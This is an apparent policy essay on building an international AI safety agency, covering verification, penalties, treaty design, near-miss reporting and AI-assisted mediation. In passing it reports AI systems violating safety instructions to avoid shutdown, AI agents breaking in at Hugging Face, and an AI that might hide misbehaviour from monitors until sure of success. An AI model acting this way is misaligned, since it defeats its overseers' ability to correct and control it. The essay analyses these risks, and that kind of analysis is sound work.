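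*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggested that states would accept less of a burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a fairly low priority, but that this might change as the dangers became more pressing. By late 2026, presidents were discussing AI at summits, so AI security had become a higher priority. But there was still no sign that the United States or China would admit the other's inspectors.

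The attack was perhaps too small a shock to test the belief properly. It killed nobody, and people could interpret it to fit what they already thought. Bessent, for example, argued after Shenzhen that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Waiting for a larger warning would be unwise. Suppose there are, on average, 20 serious warnings for every catastrophe, and one warning in ten leads to an effective institution. There would still be a one-in-three chance of a catastrophe before such an institution existed.

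### Sceptics and voters

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely. He said that calls for a comprehensive ban made political sense but that verifying one would be practically impossible. Governments would keep their most advanced work secret, AI has both civilian and military uses, and it spreads quickly to many users.

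Like Afina and Lewis's objection, this is much more convincing for models that people already have than for the largest training runs. Kozyulin also thought the Pentagon's attitude would matter a lot, because the US military understands how hard AI is to control. Russia's attitude would matter more to enforcement than to detection, since Russia has few frontier AI chips but can veto Security Council resolutions.

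American voters might accept more than their government does, but the evidence that they would support a treaty is weak. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties. Someone who wants AI to slow down may still object to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre, or to slowing down unless China does too. Coleman and colleagues' surveys also suggest that people give extinction risk much less priority when they have to rank it against ordinary issues, so a president might not lose many votes by either signing a treaty or refusing to.

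Domestic politics could still create an opening. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible. If that holds for AI, supporters of an agency should have a draft treaty ready before the next change of leadership in Washington or Beijing, because the opportunity may be brief.

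### Who would punish a great power?

Brundage thinks an AI agency would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts. The IAEA largely had both in Iran, but countries still went to war. He concludes that even a trusted agency can't tell governments what to do about a state unwilling to follow the rules. Rules that everyone can accept may also cover only the most extreme risks, though he thinks a shared minimum would still ease some of the pressure on rivals.

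The United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions, so any penalty for either would have to come from elsewhere. Coe and Vaynman treat sanctions, sabotage, air strikes and building up one's own weapons as much the same, because a country can use any of them to stop a rival from gaining an advantage, but only at a sacrifice. The differences matter for AI, because a country that responds to a violation by racing to build AI too makes a catastrophe more likely for everyone.

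Most proposals rely on denying chips to violators, but a penalty deters a country only if complying would avoid it. The United States already withholds its best chips from China for reasons that have little to do with safety. According to Bessent, the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence in November 2026 was NVIDIA's second-tier H200, and Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. Cutting China off would therefore hurt it less than it once would have, and even less once China can make good chips itself. The United States could instead offer better chips in return for inspections, but that would strengthen its main rival.

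China has similar leverage. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and magnets. The United States was still trying to restore normal shipments in September 2026, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). So each country can hurt the other without using force. In the top row of the payoff table, a penalty worth 4 points would reduce the score for racing alone from 13 to 9. Holding back together would then score higher than racing alone, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance problem.

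But both countries already use these restrictions in ordinary trade disputes. If China has cut off rare earths over a tariff, it can't cut them off again to punish a secret training run. For the restrictions to work as penalties for breaking an AI agreement, the two governments would have to reserve some of them for that purpose, and neither has shown any interest in doing so.

Smaller countries have some power too. Companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan dominate the production of chipmaking machines and advanced chips, so together the two countries could seriously damage American AI. But both depend on the United States for their security, and it is hard to imagine Taiwan punishing its main protector over a training run.

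The remaining option is to attack the data centre with malware or missiles, or by cutting its power. *Plan A*'s "mutually assured compute destruction" is a threat of this kind. An attack would work much faster than sanctions, which may matter if the violator is only weeks from a decisive lead. But Israel and the United States could bomb Iran's enrichment plants partly because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them.

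False alarms make the threat more dangerous. Suppose a country cheats in 2% of years, and its rival detects 90% of real violations but also wrongly reports a violation in 5% of honest years. About 73% of the rival's alarms would be false, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking an honest country. The incident channel could help by giving the accused country a chance to explain, although a cheating country would also use it to gain time.

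Threatening force would also make inspections harder to agree on. After two rounds of bombing, Iran had good reason to ask for assurances that nobody would misuse what the IAEA's inspectors learned. A government that expects its rival to bomb any data centre used to break the rules has a strong reason to hide where its data centres are. Trade penalties don't have this problem, because a country can stop selling chips or rare earths to its rival without knowing where the rival's data centres are.

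## Can an agency be built to offset its designers' limits without becoming a danger itself?

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors onto the rocks. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, then has them tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship is past. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses is no better at resisting the song than before, but his preparations keep that weakness from doing harm.

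The designers of an AI agency could try something similar. They are likely to put off hard decisions, write rules before they understand the technology, believe what suits them and neglect dangers that have never happened. People in other fields have built safeguards against each of these failings, some of which have decades of results.

### Who holds the rope?

Elster later became more doubtful about precommitment in politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he accepted a historian's objection that politicians mostly try to bind others, such as their successors, rather than themselves. A president who signs an AI treaty may give up little, while the next president inherits limits they never agreed to. Ulysses also had a crew to keep him tied up, but a great power has nobody to hold it to its commitments.

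Independent central banks are the best-studied example. A government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates for a quick boom, even if inflation follows. Many parliaments have therefore handed the decision to a bank whose governor they can't easily dismiss. The economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that, among 16 rich countries, those with more independent central banks had experienced lower inflation since the 1950s and no worse growth. The economist Adam Posen replied that a strong lobby against inflation probably leads countries to have both low inflation and an independent bank. Turkey's president dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021 while pushing for low rates, and official inflation passed 85% in 2022. Other causes contributed, but the episode suggests that legal independence gives little protection once a leader is willing to override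 it.

An AI agency would have a harder job than a central bank. Everyone can see from the monthly inflation figures whether a central bank is failing, but nobody publishes a similar measure of catastrophic risk that would show whether an AI agency is.

Designers can also set a response in advance. Normally, any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, however, if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint in August 2025, and Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning a month later. But both countries called the step invalid and refused to recognise it.

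So an automatic trigger can keep a veto from blocking a penalty, but it can't make unwilling states carry out the penalty. An AI agency could adopt a similar rule under which chip exports to a violator would stop unless members voted to continue them. A thirty-day wait would be too long, though, since a developer with enough chips could finish a very large training run in that time.

### A treaty designed to tighten

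The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did not know how bad the damage was. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier but had not yet proved what caused it. The treaty therefore asked rich countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals, CFCs, by the end of the 1990s. But it also included a procedure for tightening the limits:

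1. Panels of scientific, technical and economic experts review the evidence at least every four years.
2. A government proposes a stricter limit on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the secretariat sends the proposal to all members at least six months before they meet.
3. The members try to reach a consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change.
4. Six months after formal notice, the new limit binds every member, including those that voted against it. No parliament has to ratify it.

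In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to end rich countries' use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. In about five years, they had gone from promising to halve CFC use to promising to end it, with an earlier deadline. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by around 2040.

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence for the weak version of the designers' limits argument. Its designers knew in 1987 that they knew too little, and they wrote a treaty that could improve as they learned. By contrast, any state can decline the IAEA's Additional Protocol.

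The procedure can tighten limits on chemicals already on the list, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members of an AI treaty could use such a procedure to lower a limit on training compute, but they would need an amendment to cover a new way of making models more capable, unless the original text defined the subject broadly enough. The procedure is also slow for AI, since a change takes at least a year to go from proposal to effect and the largest training runs grow about fivefold in a year.

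Two other advantages of the ozone treaty would not carry over to AI. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, could expect to sell the substitutes, so a ban did not threaten its business in the way that a halt to frontier training would threaten OpenAI's. Countries could also detect violations of the ozone treaty by sampling the air, which would not reveal a secret training run. When emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, rose in the 2010s, researchers detected the increase at monitoring stations and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

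### Scientists who don't need permission

People tend to believe what suits them, and a minister whose country leads in AI has an incentive to believe the risks are exaggerated. An independent panel of scientists is supposed to make that belief harder to sustain.

According to the UN, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its AI panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel and the related talks on AI governance a "significant overreach". Ukraine abstained because it suspected that Russia's nominee had a conflict of interest. The panel published its first report less than five months later. The UN's climate panel takes years over its main assessments, partly because governments approve the summaries line by line. The AI panel needs no such approval, which makes it faster but also makes its findings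 easier for governments to disown.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's capabilities. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act well but may get it only when it is too late. The report counts more than 40 types of tools that governments and companies already use to govern AI, and says that the tools' real-world effects are rarely measured. Anyone who proposes an AI agency therefore has little evidence about what works, even within individual countries.

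Large panels also tend to say only what nearly everyone accepts. If each of 40 members independently had a 5% chance of objecting to a claim, the chance of no objections would be only 13%. The panel asks for "broad consensus" instead of unanimity, which helps. Still, its September brief said that some experts find it plausible that AI might lead to human extinction, that others dismiss the idea and that no reliable estimate exists, which lets a government keep whatever opinion it had before.

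Experts who are independent of governments can still share assumptions. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argued that the panel's first report defined AI in a way that left out the people who build it. Tucker and colleagues made a similar complaint about the September brief, which described AI agents as having "willingly" risked their own reward for the good of the group. They think this treats plausible text as evidence of a motive, and the wording does go further than the evidence requires. But the agents did break in at Hugging Face, and the panel's warning about weak safeguards doesn't depend on what, if anything, they wanted.

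At the report's launch, António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). A science panel can take away the excuse of ignorance, which helps with officials who have not thought about the danger, but much less with those who have and prefer to race.

### Learning from near misses

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the other airline.

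The US aviation regulator then set up a system for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA has since received more than two million reports. Flying has become far safer, though better aircraft and training also contributed.

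Near misses give warning of a rare disaster before it happens. Suppose a fault in AI systems causes 100 near misses for every catastrophe, spread evenly across five companies, and staff recognise one in ten. Each company will notice about two and may dismiss them as flukes, but together the companies will notice about ten, which are harder to dismiss.

An AI agency could copy the confidentiality and limited immunity of aviation incident reporting, and its separation of those who collect reports from those who punish. But pilots can die in their own accidents, so they have a stronger reason to report than an engineer whose company is about to launch a product. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said in the panel's September announcement that practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity may not be enough as agents become harder to monitor.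 Unlike an aircraft, an AI system might also hide its misbehaviour until it was sure of success, which could leave no near misses to report.

### Could AI help people govern AI?

AI could make some of these devices work better. It could read inspection records faster than any official and flag an agency's outdated forecasts. It might also help rivals find terms that both can accept, and researchers have tested a similar use.

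*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator built largely at Google DeepMind and named the "Habermas machine" after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Across the experiments, 5,734 people in Britain discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member of a small group privately wrote an opinion. The machine then drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support. The members ranked these statements and criticised the top-ranked one, and the machine revised it.

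In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. In other experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the first version 64% to 68% of the time. They also ranked revisions higher when the machine had received their criticisms than when it had not, so they did not prefer the revisions only because they had put more effort in. Group members' opinions moved closer together after they used the machine, but not after they only read one another's views.

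The human mediators were fairly weak competition. They were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, and they could not revise their statements after criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. More importantly for treaties, the participants had nothing to lose by agreeing, whereas diplomats have instructions from their governments, and finding wording that everyone likes is seldom the hard part of their job.

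*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), by Tessler and others, proposes that an AI mediator could set out where a group agrees and where it still differs, as an agenda for later talks. Such an agenda would probably help arms negotiators more than a statement of common ground. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because people have too little time to read and reply to everyone.

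Others are less keen on using AI in deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's objection that a machine built to maximise agreement may work against deliberation, in which people should be free to go on disagreeing. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a less favourable survey of 1,850 Germans about AI's usefulness in deliberation, though the survey did not test any AI's output.

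The deeper problem is that people would be relying on AI to help them control AI, which they want to control because they doubt that they can trust it. A treaty on frontier AI would regulate Google, whose researchers made the mediator. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the machine writes 16 drafts, uses predictions of each member's preferences to pick one, and does this four times. Members therefore see only four of the 64 drafts. If the step that discards the other 60 were slightly biased towards weak inspections, the four that remain could all still look reasonable. The UN panel's first report says that AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratories to avoid being shut down.

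The circle is less of a problem where people can easily check the answer. If an AI program identifies a warehouse in a satellite image as a possible data centre, an inspector can visit it. If it forecasts next year's models, people can score the forecast a year later. But if it rates a new model as safe, people may be unable to check until it is too late. An agency could compare assessments by AI systems from rival companies and countries, which helps as long as the systems don't all share the same flaw.

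A few people conclude from the failures of human institutions that humanity should build a superhuman AI as fast as it can. They argue that nuclear war will happen sooner or later if people stay in charge, and that a superhuman AI would govern better because it would belong to no nation or faction. But such an AI could still have aims of its own, and in practice a company or a state would control it at first. They are right that waiting is also risky. Suppose the yearly chance of a nuclear war that ends civilisation is 0.5%, or about 10% over 20 years. If waiting those 20 years cuts the risk from superhuman AI from 20% to 5%, the total risk falls to about 14% and waiting is worth it. If waiting cuts the AI risk only to 15%, the total rises to about 23%. The case for hurrying therefore depends on nuclear war being quite likely and on time doing little to make AI safer. The second claim is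 hard to defend when people have only just begun to study the problem.

### What if the agency works too well?

A binding rule can keep leaders from correcting mistakes as well as from making them. In the 1920s, many governments promised to exchange their currency for gold, partly to keep themselves from printing too much money. When the Depression came, the promise kept them from rescuing their economies, and the countries that broke it early generally recovered sooner. An AI treaty could likewise lock in a limit that turned out to block useful medicine without addressing the real danger.

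The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known case for very strong control. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (good) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from sand in a microwave oven, somebody would. Bostrom argues that to survive such a discovery, a world would need extremely effective policing of individuals, strong global governance or both. To show what such policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones. He presents this as a possibility to think about, and he acknowledges that such a system could make tyranny worse.

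The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that a world government set up to manage catastrophic risks could be as bad as the risks themselves. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he argued that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not last because their founders died and less fanatical successors took over, and because their subjects could see that people in freer countries lived better. A world government would have no freer neighbours, and new technology might solve the problem of succession. Caplan guessed a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He raised this to 25% if a world government of any kind came about, and cut it to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall.

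These are one man's guesses, but they show that the disagreement depends on how much an agency would raise the risk of tyranny. Suppose an agency would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 2%, and that lasting tyranny would be as bad as extinction. The agency would be well worth having if it raised the chance of lasting tyranny by one percentage point, but the world would be better off without it if it raised that chance by 25 points. An inspectorate like the IAEA is nowhere near a world government, and in almost seventy years it has erred mainly by being too weak. A body that controlled the world's most capable AI would be much closer to a world government.

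AI also strengthens Caplan's worry about succession, because AI systems could watch people and enforce orders without growing old or losing faith. But rejecting international control wouldn't remove the risk of lasting tyranny, because companies could also create it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* warns that if companies keep racing and manage to control what they build, a tiny group or even one person could command the only superintelligent AI systems for some months. It therefore recommends open research and dozens of competing companies.

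### One agency or several?

In a 2020 paper, the governance researchers Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked whether the world should govern AI through one central body or many scattered ones. A central body has more political weight, costs less to take part in, and makes it harder for a government to shop around for the forum with the weakest rules. But it can be slow and brittle, and it has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. They concluded that the details of its design matter most, and that locking in a bad central institution could be worse than leaving governance scattered.

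In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) describe the drawbacks of fragmented AI governance. By November 2025 there were 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide, yet 118 countries belonged to none of the existing international ones. They accept that smaller groups such as the G7 move faster on technical standards, but argue that only the UN includes everyone. They propose one framework with separate annexes on subjects such as testing frontier models and sharing computing power.

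Within AI policy, the case for a single international body is strongest for catastrophic risk, because a developer could escape a limit on dangerous training if even one country didn't adopt it. Countries don't have a similar need for uniform rules about chatbots in schools. An agency responsible for both would have more power than it needed and more disputes that could stall its work.

### Building the most powerful AI together

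Some proposals would have governments build advanced AI jointly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes one version in detail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The note models the project on Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its partners ran the first global satellite network.

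The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would ban the largest training runs outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

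MacAskill tentatively prefers this to the alternatives. An American government project would give one country too much power. A regulated private race would leave less time to fix problems, and a UN project would be fairer but harder to bring about. He worries that his own version could be bureaucratic and concentrate power. It would also probably exclude China, at least as a founder, which could lead to a race or a conflict. And it would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so the project would speed up AI in order to be able to slow it down later. That is a serious gamble, because governments that have spent a trillion dollars to get ahead may not want to pause.

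The voting rules also need care. The founders would hold 67% of the shares, and all countries that kept the rules would share another 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought all 23%, the American share of the votes would rise to about 68% unless the treaty capped it. The United States could then meet the two-thirds requirement by itself, and its only restraint would be the need to win over five other founders.

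### Governed without a vote

MacAskill admits that his list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world’s population". Countries whose only participation was to refrain from large training runs would get cheap access to some models and a small share of the profits. Together they would hold 10% of the shares, half divided equally among countries and half by population. Nigeria, with almost 3% of the world's people, would get about 0.2%. A country would need more than 1% of the investment to sit on the board.

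Poorer states have complained about this kind of arrangement for some time. When the General Assembly appointed its AI panel, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, asked for "fair inclusion" in shaping the rules. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which only 30 offer the chips AI needs. An agency that restricted downloadable models would make the other countries more dependent on foreign companies. Camelli and de Mooij add that small states may end up negotiating with firms as well as governments.

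An AI catastrophe would kill people in poorer states such as Nigeria too, so these states have an interest in a working agency even if they have little say in it. But they have reason to doubt that an agency run by the leaders in AI would limit itself to preventing catastrophes. The agency would need the poorer states' help, since a company could smuggle chips through any of them or build a data centre in one.

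The ozone treaty suggests an answer. In 1990, its members changed the voting rule so that a stricter limit needs a two-thirds majority overall, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply and a fund to pay for it, governed by a committee with equal numbers from both groups. Neither side could impose terms on the other, and the limits still became stricter. For AI, money and votes would be easier to grant than extra time, because a temporary exemption for one country could lead to a catastrophe for all.

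### Keeping the agency within bounds

A narrow mandate is the simplest way to keep an agency from becoming too powerful. Inspectors who may count chips and check large training runs, but may not read users' messages or decide what models say about politics, would be of little use to a tyrant. This works as long as dangerous training needs a large data centre. If better methods eventually let people train dangerous models on a few ordinary computers, inspectors would have to watch far more people, and the agency would move closer to the mass surveillance of Bostrom's freedom tags. Slowing the spread of such methods may therefore protect liberty as well as safety, although restricting research also reduces freedom.

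Designers can also split powers. In MacAskill's plan, the members would encrypt the model's weights and divide them so nobody could use them unless six of the nine founders agreed. If each founder independently had a 20% chance of being willing to misuse the model, the chance of six or more being willing would be about 0.3%. But the founders are close allies, so they would not be fully independent, and half the data centres would be in the United States.

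Every founder's leaders would also have a switch that could shut down the data centres. This protects the others if the United States tries to take over, but it makes the system fragile. If each founder had a 5% chance in a given year of using the switch by mistake or as a threat, at least one would use it in 37% of years. An unnecessary shutdown is acceptable for a project that builds dangerous AI, but it would be much worse for a system that hospitals relied on.

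Expiry dates limit the harm from mistakes that nobody can foresee. MacAskill's treaty would be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat did this successfully. Its interim agreement of 1964 gave the United States 61% of the votes, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member at 40%. But a satellite call needs a partner at the other end, so the United States had a reason to keep its partners happy. A country that controlled superintelligent AI might not need partners and could ignore the expiry date. The new terms would therefore have to take effect before anyone had such a lead, but MacAskill's deadline could fall up to five years after AGI.

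An expiry date can also destroy an agency that works. If members had an 80% chance of renewing a treaty at each five-year review, it would have only a 41% chance of surviving four reviews. It would be safer to let inspections continue unless members voted to end them, and to let emergency powers lapse unless members voted to renew them, as the emergency limits on training do in MIRI's draft treaty.
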